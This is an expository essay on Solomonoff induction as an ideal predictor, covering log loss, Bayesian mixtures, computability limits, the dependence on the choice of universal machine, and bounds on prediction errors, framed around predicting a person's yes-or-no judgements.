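# Solomonoff induction as an ideal predictor of human judgements, and why it cannot in general predict itself

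## Background: predicting a sequence with probabilities and programs

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical definition of ideal prediction. Given the first part of a sequence, it takes every computer program that could have produced that part, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts the next item from what those programs print next. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in the 1960s. Predicting by Bayes's rule requires a prior, which is a set of weights on the rival hypotheses before any data arrive, and it is rarely clear which prior to choose. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, credits Solomonoff with showing that a single "universal" distribution can replace any computable prior and lead to almost the same predictions. However, no program can compute the universal distribution.

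Suppose someone had the best conceivable predictor. They might ask whether it could predict what a person would judge, for instance on a moral question the person never had time to think through, and whether it could predict a world that contains the predictor itself, where people read its forecasts and act on them. Predicting a person's judgements is largely a matter of data and error bounds. Predicting a world that contains the predictor is harder, because there is a limit on what programs can work out about other programs.

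### One bit at a time

Bits, each 0 or 1, appear one at a time. Before each bit, the predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1, using only the earlier bits. Once the bit appears, the predictor receives a penalty that depends on how poor the forecast was.

Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, describes sequence prediction as a game against Nature and starts with two simple players. One always gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1. The other follows Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(t + 2) after t bits, k of them ones. This probability starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after a single 1, and reaches 3/4 after two. Laplace's rule learns only how common each symbol is, so on the sequence 010101... its predictions stay close to 1/2 for ever, even though the pattern is obvious.

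Most data do not come as bits, but a fixed code can convert them. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010), the English translation of a 1971 Moscow dissertation, numbers the strings: the empty string is 0, the string "0" is 1, "1" is 2, "00" is 3, and so on. To combine two strings into one, Levin writes every bit of the first string twice, then the marker 01, then the second string unchanged. The pair (10, 011) becomes 110001011. Someone reading this two bits at a time finds only 11 and 00 until the marker, which shows where the first string ends. The same method can store a question with a person's yes-or-no answer, using the question's text in bits as the first string and a single bit for the answer as the second. After a thousand such records and the text of a new question, predicting the person's answer is a matter of predicting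 one bit.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, grants that real data may arrive all at once, that the setting leaves out any choice about which data to gather, and that experience must first be divided into discrete pieces, which affects the predictions. For example, a firm yes and a reluctant yes look the same if the code uses only one bit for each answer. Sterkenburg still calls the set-up very general, to the extent that other learning problems can be coded back into it. That seems right for questions about the limits of prediction, because a predictor that fails in this simple setting will also fail in a richer one that contains it.

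A predictor's bit-by-bit forecasts fix a probability for every finite string, by multiplication. Write μ(x) for the probability that the sequence begins with the string x. Then μ gives the empty string probability 1, and

μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x),

because x has to continue with one bit or the other. Going the other way, the forecast that bit b comes after x is the ratio μ(xb)/μ(x), as long as μ(x) is above zero. So the same mathematical object can serve as a predictor or as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A sequence with no chance in it at all is the special case in which μ gives probability 1 to every initial stretch of that one sequence.

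### Log loss and regret

The usual penalty is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, measured in bits. The predictor loses 0.15 bits if that probability was 0.9, 1 bit if it was 0.5, and 3.3 bits if it was 0.1. If the probability was 0, the loss is infinite, and the predictor's total loss stays infinite however well it predicts afterwards.

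A predictor minimizes its average log loss by stating the true probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the losses on the symbols of a string x add up to −log₂ μ(x). On the string 111, the fifty-fifty rule loses 3 bits, while Laplace's rule assigns a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 and loses 2 bits. On 010, Laplace's rule assigns a probability of 1/12 and loses about 3.6 bits, while the fifty-fifty rule again loses 3.

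Total loss alone is a poor measure of skill, since even a forecaster who knows that a coin is fair loses 1 bit on every toss. Regret is more useful. It is a predictor's total loss minus a rival's total loss on the same sequence. Relative to the fifty-fifty rule, Laplace's rule has a regret of −1 bit on 111 and about +0.6 bits on 010. Any predictor can serve as the rival. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses one that already has the true probabilities, and calls the difference cumulative excess log loss. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) doesn't assume that true probabilities exist and lets an adversary pick the sequence. Regret still makes sense there because both predictors face the same bits. Regret also suits human answers, some of which may be nearly as unpredictable as a coin toss, because it doesn't penalize a predictor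 for losses that its rival couldn't avoid either.

### Mixing hypotheses

A Bayesian mixture is a predictor built from other predictors, called hypotheses. It gives each hypothesis a positive weight and predicts the weighted average of their forecasts. When a bit arrives, the mixture updates by multiplying each weight by the probability its hypothesis assigned to that bit, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to one again.

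Suppose a person answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and we have two hypotheses about them. Under the "agreeable" hypothesis, each answer is yes with probability 0.9, and under the "coin" hypothesis, with probability 0.5. Each hypothesis starts with weight 1/2, so the mixture gives the first yes a probability of 0.7. If the first answer is yes, the weights become 0.45 and 0.25, which rescale to 0.64 and 0.36, and the probability of another yes rises to 0.76. After a second yes, it rises to 0.81. After ten in a row, the agreeable hypothesis has more than 99 per cent of the weight, and the mixture's forecast is almost the same as that hypothesis's.

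Having to learn adds only a little to the mixture's loss. Over those ten answers, the agreeable hypothesis loses 1.52 bits and the mixture loses 2.52, a regret of just under 1 bit. The regret can't exceed 1 bit even over a longer run, because the mixture gives every string at least half the probability that the agreeable hypothesis gives it, and halving a probability adds exactly one bit of loss.

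A mixture cannot move weight to a hypothesis that is missing from its list. If the person in fact alternates between yes and no, neither hypothesis above captures the pattern, and no amount of data will help. The list, or hypothesis class, is the set of possible data sources to which the predictor gives positive weight, and choosing it means making assumptions about the world. David Hume's problem of induction therefore remains, because the data alone cannot justify the choice of list. But the list may be infinite, with weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and it is tempting to make it as wide as possible.

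Solomonoff made the class of hypotheses wide by including everything that a program can calculate. Programs are finite strings, so they fit in a single numbered list, yet together they cover every hypothesis that anyone could specify in enough detail to calculate with. It is still an assumption that this class is wide enough. Sterkenburg cites a remark by the statistician Schervish that nature, as far as anyone knows, does not share the limits on what statisticians can compute.

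### Programs, and what they cannot decide

Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation imitates a tireless clerk working on a long paper tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing a symbol. At every step the clerk looks at one square and follows a finite table of instructions, which uses the symbol there and the clerk's current state to determine what to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Such a table is a Turing machine, and it amounts to one program. A universal machine is a Turing machine that takes the code of any other machine, followed by an input, and does what that machine would do with the input. A general-purpose computer is a universal machine, except that its memory is limited. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can carry out every procedure that a person could follow mechanically.

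Some programs finish and others run forever, and no program can tell the two kinds apart in every case. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual short proof. Suppose a program D could always determine correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. Then someone could write a program q that takes the code of any program p and uses D to check whether p halts when given its own code. If D answers yes, q loops forever, and if D answers no, q stops. When q is run on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what D predicts. This contradicts the assumption that D is always correct, so D cannot exist.

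Hamkins and Nenu show that Turing proved a close equivalent of this result in his 1936 paper, that no program can decide whether a given program will ever print a given symbol. Turing usually gets credit for the halting proof itself, but the paper does not contain that proof or the word "halt". Stephen Kleene published the halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

The proof works because no answer is consistent with the rule "do the opposite". A fixed point of a rule is a value that the rule returns unchanged. For example, 2 is a fixed point of "halve the number and add one", but swapping yes and no has no fixed point. If people read a forecast before they act, it can be accurate only if it is a fixed point of their reaction, meaning that publishing it makes the event exactly as probable as forecast.

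The halting problem is an obstacle to weighing all programs by what they print next, because some programs stop printing without any sign that they have done so. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that prints one more digit each time it finds a new pair of twin primes (primes that differ by two). If there are only finitely many such pairs, the program eventually stops printing, but it keeps searching larger and larger numbers rather than getting stuck in a loop. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* concludes that the halting problem makes the mixture over all programs, and any good approximation to it, uncomputable.

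### Degrees of computability

Functions can fail to be computable in different ways, and the differences matter here. A function is computable if some program, given any input and a required precision, always finishes and returns a value within that precision. The forecasts of Laplace's rule are computable in this sense.

A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approach its value from below, even if the program cannot tell us how close its current estimate is. For example, let H(p) be 1 if program p halts and 0 if it does not. A program can start with the estimate 0, run p, and change the estimate to 1 if p halts. The estimate never decreases and eventually reaches the right value, but someone who still sees 0 after a billion steps cannot tell whether it will change later. H is not computable, because a program that could compute H(p) to within a quarter could decide whether any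 given program halts, which no program can do.

Limit computability is a weaker condition still. A function is limit-computable if a program's guesses eventually settle on the right value, even if they move up and down first and nothing signals that they have settled. For example, given two programs p and q, let the value be 1 if p halts and q does not, and 0 otherwise. The guess starts at 0, rises to 1 if p halts while q is still running, and falls back to 0 if q later halts. It changes at most twice, but while q is still running there is in general no way to tell whether it will change again.

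A ratio is often less computable than its numerator and denominator, because when approximations to both rise, their ratio can rise or fall. The Solomonoff predictor's forecasts are ratios of string probabilities. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that the string probabilities are lower semicomputable but the forecasts are only limit-computable. They regard limit-computability as the least one should ask of an ideal, because an ordinary machine can approach a limit-computable value, whereas approaching anything less computable requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops.

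Sterkenburg is more skeptical, because a forecaster who must answer today has to stop the approximation at some point. If a program picks the stopping point, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which lacks the universal guarantee. If no program could pick it, the ideal was never attainable. The objection is strong against anyone who hopes to run the predictor, but weaker against someone who only wants to know what an ideal forecast would be.

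### Where the idea came from

*Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) recounts that Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago in the late 1940s and attended the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's courses. Carnap wanted an inductive logic that would determine how strongly a body of evidence supports a prediction. In papers that appeared in 1963, Hilary Putnam read this as the hope for a universal learning machine and attacked it with a proof that no computable method can eventually learn every computable pattern. This reading was somewhat unfair, because Carnap had denied that degrees of support are computable in general. He also thought no physicist would seriously consider Putnam's example of a law, that the prime-numbered positions in a series are red. Solomonoff, however, did want a universal learning machine. He circulated a manuscript called "An Inductive Inference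 Machine" at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, issued a technical report in 1960, and published a two-part paper in 1964. The abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) proposes that almost all problems of induction come down to extrapolating one very long sequence of symbols, and cautions that "few rigorous results are presented". Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, supplied the rigour in a 1970 article with Alexander Zvonkin and in his 1971 dissertation. Levin's version uses lower semicomputable semimeasures, which are probability assignments in which some probability may be missing because a program may stop producing output. Solomonoff welcomed the new framework but disliked the missing probability, and he had a long technical argument with Levin in favour of rescaling to remove it.

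## Defining the predictor: programs, weights and the choice of machine

The Solomonoff predictor, M, has two standard definitions. One, following Solomonoff, sums over programs. The other, following Levin, mixes infinitely many hypotheses, much as the example above mixed two, "agreeable" and "coin".

### Writing a program by tossing coins

The first definition uses a monotone machine, a Turing machine that reads its program bit by bit from one tape and prints its output bit by bit on another. It cannot move backwards on either tape, so it cannot change a bit it has printed. If the machine is universal and a fair coin toss determines each bit of its program, M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x.

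The coin produces any particular program of n bits with probability 2^−n, so

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|,

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. The sum includes only minimal programs, meaning those that need their last bit in order to produce x. Otherwise it would count the same coin tosses more than once. Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, points out that if 0, 1 and 01 all counted as separate programs, their weights would be 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which already add up to more than 1.

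### Mixing every semimeasure

The second definition starts from the hypotheses. A semimeasure ν is like the probability assignments μ described earlier, except that some probability may disappear along the way:

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x),

and the empty string has a probability of at most 1. Number all the lower semicomputable semimeasures ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on. Give each one a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to no more than 1, and let

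M(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x).

The weights must be lower semicomputable too.

In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved that the two definitions yield exactly the same family of predictors. Textbooks had previously shown only that the two kinds of predictor agree up to constant factors.

Every sum over programs is a mixture because a universal machine fed with coin tosses first reads a code word that picks out some machine T, and then runs T on the remaining tosses. A five-bit code word comes up with probability 1/32, so T contributes to the total with weight 1/32. The output of T on random tosses follows a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every such semimeasure comes from some machine.

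Conversely, one can build a machine to match a given set of weights. For example, a hypothesis with weight 3/8, which is 1/4 + 1/8, gets one two-bit code word and one three-bit code word. The two definitions differ only at the empty string, which has probability 1 under the first and less than 1 under the second.

Choosing a machine and choosing weights are therefore the same decision. Either way, M dominates each νᵢ, meaning that M(x) is at least wᵢνᵢ(x), because every term in the mixture is positive. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the factor wᵢ as 2^−K(νᵢ), where K(νᵢ) is the length of the shortest program for νᵢ.

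### Where the missing probability goes

A program that prints 01 and then nothing more adds to M(01), but not to M(010) or M(011). Wood and colleagues show that some probability is lost this way after every string. For any program that prints a string x of n bits, a slightly longer program runs it until n bits have appeared and then stops. The extra length is a fixed number of bits plus K(n), the length of the shortest program that outputs the number n. So at least a fraction c × 2^−K(n) of M(x) is lost, for some constant c above zero.

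This leak also distinguishes M from other dominant predictors. Wood and colleagues take a dominant semimeasure and change its first forecast to exactly 1/2 for each bit, so no probability is missing at that step. The result is still dominant, but it cannot be a mixture of all the semimeasures, because every such mixture, like M, leaks at the first step.

Sterkenburg doubts that the missing probability is the chance that the sequence ends, or that the person stops answering. If the data might end, the code for the data could include a symbol for that, just as a survey can record "no answer". Sterkenburg sees semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity. No program can list all the computable measures and nothing else, because it would have to determine which programs produce output forever. But a program can list all the monotone machines, including those that stop producing output.

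Normalised M removes the leak by rescaling each forecast. After x, its probability for the next bit b is

M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

This normalisation doesn't change the odds of the next bit being 0 rather than 1. Leike and Hutter note that normalised M never gives a string less probability than M does, so it keeps M's dominance and its log loss is never larger than M's.

### A toy version

M has infinitely many hypotheses, but three are enough to show how the weights change. Suppose the fair coin has weight 1/4, "all zeros" has 1/8 and "alternate 01" has 1/16. In the table, each of these weights is multiplied by the probability that its hypothesis assigned to the bits so far.

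| Bits so far | Fair coin | All zeros | Alternate 01 | Normalised forecast for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 5/7 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 3/5 |
| 01 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 | 3/4 |
| 0101 | 1/64 | 0 | 1/16 | 9/10 |
| 010101 | 1/256 | 0 | 1/16 | 33/34 |

The first 1 rules out "all zeros". The coin started with four times the weight of the alternating rule, but its weight halves with every bit, so after six bits the alternating rule has 16 times the weight of the coin.

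None of these three hypotheses leaks probability. If we add a program with weight 1/32 that prints 010101 and stops, the unnormalised forecast after 010101 is 33/50 for 0 and 1/50 for 1. The other 16/50 is missing because the new program prints no next bit. Normalising brings the forecast for 0 back to 33/34.

The program that stops still affects earlier forecasts. After 0101, it agrees with the alternating rule and raises the normalised forecast for 0 from 9/10 to 13/14. One could instead exclude every program that eventually stops producing output. Leike and Hutter also studied this variant and found that it is not even limit-computable on some universal machines.

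### Normalised or not, measures or semimeasures

Normalised M is the natural choice for forecasting a yes-or-no answer, because its two probabilities sum to one and it predicts at least as well as plain M. Normalising makes the string probabilities only limit-computable, but this matters little to someone who just wants forecasts, since those were already only limit-computable. Plain M is more convenient in proofs because it belongs to the class that it mixes.

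A more radical option is to mix only computable measures, leaving out the semimeasures. Solomonoff considered this in 1964 and noted that the mixture is not computable. Sterkenburg thinks that anyone who has given up on computing the predictor should find it more attractive than M. It yields proper probabilities without rescaling, and the assumption that a computable measure generates the data is easier to understand than the assumption that a leaky semimeasure does. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses a mixture of this kind. It includes every measure ν that a monotone machine can generate from random bits, with weights proportional to 2^−K(ν) and summing to one.

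The wider class has the advantage that a program can list its members, which makes it possible to approximate M from below. The choice of class hardly matters for an argument about a person's answers, because both mixtures give positive weight to every computable measure. If some computable measure describes the person well, both mixtures can learn it.

### Which universal machine?

The choice of machine matters more. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a "natural" universal machine, on which a string of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine on which the reverse holds. After a run of zeros, the two machines lead to opposite forecasts, and the definition of M does not specify which machine to use.

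The choice of machine can greatly change the toy mixture's forecast. Suppose the alternating rule takes ten bits on another machine, giving it a weight of 1/1,024, while a rule that alternates for six bits and then prints only ones takes four. If the coin keeps its weight of 1/4, the forecast probability of 0 after 010101 falls from 97 per cent to about 4 per cent.

The standard reply is the invariance theorem. If U and V are universal machines of the kind described above, some code word makes U behave exactly like V. If that code word has c bits, then

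M_U(x) ≥ 2^−c M_V(x)

for every string x, so the total log loss of U's predictor never exceeds that of V's by more than c bits. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with programming languages. A single constant bounds the difference between the shortest LISP program and the shortest Python program for a string, whatever the string is. The theorem does need the right kind of machine. The notes describe one that can run every program but expects it as a long run of ones, which makes some programs enormously longer, and no fixed constant covers the difference.

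The theorem's guarantee is weaker when c is large relative to the amount of data. On a record of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, the fifty-fifty rule loses exactly 1,000 bits. If c is 1,000, the theorem allows the worse machine to lose 1,000 bits more than the better one, so it doesn't guarantee that the worse machine will beat the fifty-fifty rule. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which defends the theory, accepts that for a short string and any finite continuation of it, some universal machine predicts that continuation.

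Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines and let the sequence grow, the difference in their average loss per bit shrinks to zero, but if we fix the sequence first, we can find two machines whose probabilities for it differ by as large a factor as we like. When a computable measure generates the data, both machines' forecasts approach the true probabilities with probability 1, and therefore approach each other. But for any two such predictors, there are some sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

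One response is to count only predictions that hold for every universal machine as predictions of the theory, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) does. This rule is sound, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting how a particular person would answer the next question. It allows statements about the long run, but not a statement such as "M would give 90 per cent to yes", unless the statement specifies a machine.

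### Looking for a better machine

*A Philosophical Treatise* suggests putting prior knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data. The predictor has then already seen a long string when it makes the first forecast that anyone cares about, so the choice of machine should have little effect. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* similarly gives the universal machine access to all the information we already have, which it calls our information vantage point. A rival predictor can then do better only to the extent that its own code contains further information about the data.

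To predict a person this way, we would give the predictor a library, and perhaps the person's letters, before the first question. This would help a great deal with any machine chosen in advance, but someone could still choose a machine afterwards that has a very short program for "predict normally to the end of the library, then predict 'no'".

Yudkowsky argues that nobody could rig a machine without making the trick obvious. Suppose a machine has a one-bit program for the rule "the next bit is 1 with probability 99 per cent", but needs 200 bits for Laplace's rule. On data split evenly between ones and zeros, the 99 per cent rule loses about two bits per item to Laplace's rule, which overtakes it after roughly 100 items. To keep the 99 per cent rule ahead for longer, whoever rigs the machine would have to make the program for every better rule enormous. Yudkowsky also suggests that a reasonable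 machine should be one that people could build from a few physical parts.

This works well against a rule that the data keep contradicting, but much less well against the switching rule in the toy example, which fits the first six bits perfectly. There the case for the ordinary machine rests on our sense of what is natural, and attempts to define "natural" have had little success. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to rank universal computers by letting them emulate one another at random, reasoning that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. A stable distribution for this process would have given each computer a weight without favouring any of them at the start. Müller proved that no such distribution exists on the set of all computers, although restricting the set may help in some situations. Another idea is to accept only machines that have a short translation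 program on some reference machine, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes, someone then has to choose the reference machine.

The problem is worse for an agent that acts on its predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans its actions using a universal mixture. No invariance theorem is known for AIXI, and an unlucky choice of machine can make it misbehave drastically, so the reply that works for prediction doesn't carry over to agents of this kind.

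### A hierarchy of priors

A proposal from August 2026 puts weights on the machines themselves. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, starts from a hyperprior H, which is a set of weights over universal machines, and defines

P(x) = Σ H(Uᵢ) M_Uᵢ(x).

Machines that predicted the data well gain weight relative to the others, so the data help to choose the machine.

Young wants to model how language models are trained on collections of separate texts. Ordinary M takes one long sequence, so the texts must be joined together, and M may then learn accidental facts about their order, such as that they are sorted. In Young's version, each machine assigns a probability to every text separately, so the order makes no difference. The extra loss over the whole collection, relative to the machine that generated it, is at most −log₂ of that machine's weight in H, so the average extra loss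 per text goes to zero as the collection grows.

The same method could treat a person's answers as separate records, which is an advantage if the order of the questions has no effect. But people change their minds, and an early answer can influence a later one, so a predictor that ignores order would miss these effects.

Young also proves that, on single sequences, the hierarchical predictors are the same family as the ordinary ones, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture and every ordinary M can be written in hierarchical form. The hierarchy therefore cannot remove the arbitrary choice of machine. Every hyperprior amounts to some universal machine, and Young accepts that the method depends on the hyperprior just as M depends on the machine.

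### Does simplicity do the work?

Advocates often present M as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. This reading is natural because shorter programs have more weight, which makes strings with short programs more probable.

Sterkenburg argues that simplicity is not what makes M a good predictor. The proof that M converges to the right probabilities uses only dominance, which any positive weights supply. The link between a program's weight and its length also depends on the coin being fair. If the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, the program 1111 comes up with probability 0.66 and the program 0000 with probability 0.0001, although both have four bits. Sterkenburg's earlier paper, *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), shows that other random sources, fed through suitable universal machines, produce exactly the same family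 of predictors. Sterkenburg therefore sees no reason to treat length as the essential ingredient.

"Simple" may also mean very little here. Any set of probabilities corresponds to a code in which probable strings have short descriptions, so every predictor favours simplicity under some code. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* concedes this but still defends a preference for short programs.

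Suppose a function takes each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range, and we know only that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. We want to predict its value at 0. Exactly 19^16 functions fit the data, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives 0, but the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) on division by 19 also fits, and it gives 9. Past experience with other functions can't tell us which to choose, because generalising from it raises the same problem, so we have to start with some preference. The paper proposes preferring accessible programs, meaning those that are short given the information we already have. It argues that a predictor with this preference won't do much worse than any method we could actually have used, and that we have no reason to regret doing worse than a method nobody could have found. It does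 not claim that the world must be simple.

Yudkowsky argues more generally that if there are infinitely many hypotheses but only finitely many at each level of complexity, their weights must eventually fall towards zero as complexity increases. This is because at most 100 hypotheses can have a weight of 1 per cent or more, and the same reasoning applies to any other threshold. A character in his dialogue objects that this holds for any way of counting complexity, whether or not it involves programs. The argument also allows the first million hypotheses to have their weights in any order.

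Sterkenburg seems right about convergence, though the defenders have a point about speed. Dominance guarantees only that some positive factor exists, and with a limited record of answers the size of that factor matters a great deal. Weighting by length makes the factor large for sources with short programs. But which sources have short programs depends on the machine, so the appeal to simplicity can't also justify the choice of machine. Anyone who argues that M would settle on the simplest account of someone's moral views therefore has to specify the machine and explain why simplicity as measured by that machine should apply to moral views.

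## Bounding the errors, on the whole sequence and on the part that matters

Dominance leads to a bound on M's regret in three lines. Let ν be a computable predictor whose shortest program has k bits, so that ν has weight 2^−k in the mixture. For every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^−k ν(x)

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + k

M's log loss on x ≤ ν's log loss on x + k bits.

The first line is dominance. The second takes minus the logarithm of both sides, and the third restates the result as total log loss. M's regret relative to ν is therefore at most k bits, however long the string is. The derivation assumes nothing about where x came from, so the bound holds whether the source is a coin, a person, or an opponent who knows M and chooses each bit to make M's forecast as bad as possible.

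If k is 1,000, M's total loss over the first million bits is at most 1,000 bits more than ν's, an average of 0.001 bits per forecast. Over the first 1,000 bits, the same bound allows an average of one extra bit per forecast, so it is useful only when the record is long compared with the program for ν.

The bound can help even when no program describes the source. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, considers a coin whose probability of heads is a number that no program can compute, so the true source is missing from M's class. But Laplace's rule has a short program, and over a million tosses its expected loss is only about 10 bits more than that of a predictor that knows the coin's probability of heads. M's expected loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant.

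### Sources that a program can describe

Suppose a k-bit program generates the whole infinite sequence deterministically. The predictor that corresponds to this program gives every bit a probability of 1 and has no log loss, so M's total log loss is at most k bits. (This figure and the ones below leave out a constant that depends on the universal machine.) Whenever M gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most k times in the sequence.

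The usual statement of the result sums error probabilities instead. The error at each step is 1 − p, where p is the probability that M gave to the correct bit. Since 1 − p is never more than ln(1/p), the errors add up to at most k ln 2, or about 0.693k, which is about 693 for a 1,000-bit source. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, explain that one cannot expect a much better bound on binary data because a predictor can learn at most one bit about the source at each step.

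Most interesting sources are partly random, so M cannot be expected to give the correct bit a probability near 1. At best, it can match the true probabilities, and Solomonoff proved in 1978 that it does if the source is a computable measure μ. The proof compares M with μ itself. On average over the sequences that μ produces, M's excess log loss is at most k bits, or k ln 2 in natural-log units. At each step, the expected excess in those units is at least twice the expected squared gap between M's probability for a 0 and the true one. The expected squared gaps, summed over all steps, are therefore at most half of k ln 2. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, write this bound as k ln √2, which is about 347 for a 1,000-bit source. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, sums the squared gaps for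 both symbols, which doubles the bound to about 693.

If an infinite series of squares has a finite sum, its terms must go to zero, so M's forecasts approach the true probabilities with probability 1. This result is Solomonoff's convergence theorem.

The sum also limits how often M can be far off. A gap of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of steps with such a gap is at most 347/0.01, or about 35,000. For gaps of more than 0.01, the limit rises to about 3.5 million. The bound on the average gap is more encouraging. Over the first million steps, the average is at most about 0.019, which it could reach only if the gap were the same at every step.

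These are expected values, so a few sequences could in principle have disastrous errors even if the average is acceptable. Hutter reports a sharper result showing that such sequences are unlikely. It uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. For a 1,000-bit source, the chance that the total distance exceeds 693 by more than 10 is below 1 per cent.

Someone may act on M's forecasts, for example by guessing whichever bit M gives the higher probability. Hutter bounds how much worse they would do than if they used the true probabilities. Suppose someone who knew the true probabilities would expect 100,000 wrong guesses in a million. With a 1,000-bit source, someone who relied on M would expect at most about 17,400 more. This limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of mistakes expected even with the true probabilities, so it becomes a smaller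 and smaller share of the total.

### Two kinds of guarantee

Sterkenburg distinguishes two easily confused guarantees, optimality and reliability. Optimality means that M's total log loss is never much more than that of any computable predictor. This holds on every sequence, but if every computable predictor does badly, M may do badly too. Reliability means that M's forecasts approach the true probabilities. This requires a computable source, and it holds with probability 1 rather than on every sequence.

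To argue that M would forecast someone's answers well, one must therefore assume either that some computable predictor with a fairly short program forecasts them well, or that a computable source generates the sequence. The first assumption is often easier to defend because it doesn't require a theory of how the world works.

The first guarantee does not imply the second. Sterkenburg notes that M may fail to converge to the correct bits even when some computable predictor does. M can do slightly better than that predictor on many bits and much worse on a few, and its total loss will still be within the bound. The second guarantee also has exceptions. Chernov and colleagues point out that M's forecasts can keep oscillating around the true probabilities on some sequences that count as random for the source by the standard definition. Together, these sequences have probability zero, so they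 do not contradict the theorem.

### No date for the last error

We can't tell from either guarantee when the errors will stop. With independent tosses of one coin, an estimate based on n tosses is typically off by roughly 1/√n, so we can plan how much data to collect. Chernov and colleagues state that, because M is universal, no comparably useful statement about a particular time is possible.

Suppose a source prints a billion ones and then only zeros. Its program is short, so the sum of M's errors is small. But M will almost certainly get the first zero wrong, because after a billion ones it gives another 1 a probability very close to 1. The source could instead print any number of ones that a k-bit program can specify, and the largest such number grows faster than any computable function of k. Therefore no computable function of the program's length can give a point in the sequence after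 which M will make no more large errors.

Hutter shows that after n ones in a row, M's probability for a 0 is 2^−K(n) up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs n. For most n this is below 1/n, so M soon gives a high probability to another one. But the probability for a 0 rises sharply at numbers with short descriptions, such as 2^20, because "print ones until step 2^20, then a zero" is a much shorter program than the same instruction with a typical seven-digit number. Hutter calls these magic numbers and partly defends the rises, because software engineers did expect trouble on 1 January 2000. Large rises cannot happen too often, because the sum of all the errors is finite. If a computable rule fixes every bit, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* puts M's error at step t below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps, though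 nobody can be sure that the next question is not one of the exceptions.

Chernov and colleagues bound the future errors once some data are in. They replace the length of the source's program with the length of the shortest program that describes the source given the data so far, and add K(l), where l is the number of symbols already seen. Suppose each symbol is a picture of 512 by 512 pixels in 24-bit colour, and the source repeats one complicated picture for ever. Specifying the picture takes about 6.3 million bits, so the original bound allows errors that add up to more than four million. After one picture, the data contain all the information about the source, and the new bound on all later errors is a constant. This supports the suggestion to place prior knowledge in front of the data, because whatever the predictor has already read about the source no longer counts towards the bound.

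### When only some of the bits matter

So far every bit has counted equally, but in a record of questions and answers only the forecasts of the answers matter. The questions may come from newspapers, strangers or accidents, and perhaps no program describes how they arise. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of sorting film files into colour and black-and-white. The rule is simple, but any realistic probability distribution over films would be enormously complicated, and it isn't clear what "realistic" would mean.

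The bounds above on M's errors grow with the length of the program needed to produce both the questions and the answers. If a million-bit program generates the questions and a 1,000-bit program answers them, the bound allows errors totalling about 694,000 on the whole sequence, and many of these could fall on the answers. If no computable source produces the questions, there is no guarantee of closeness at all.

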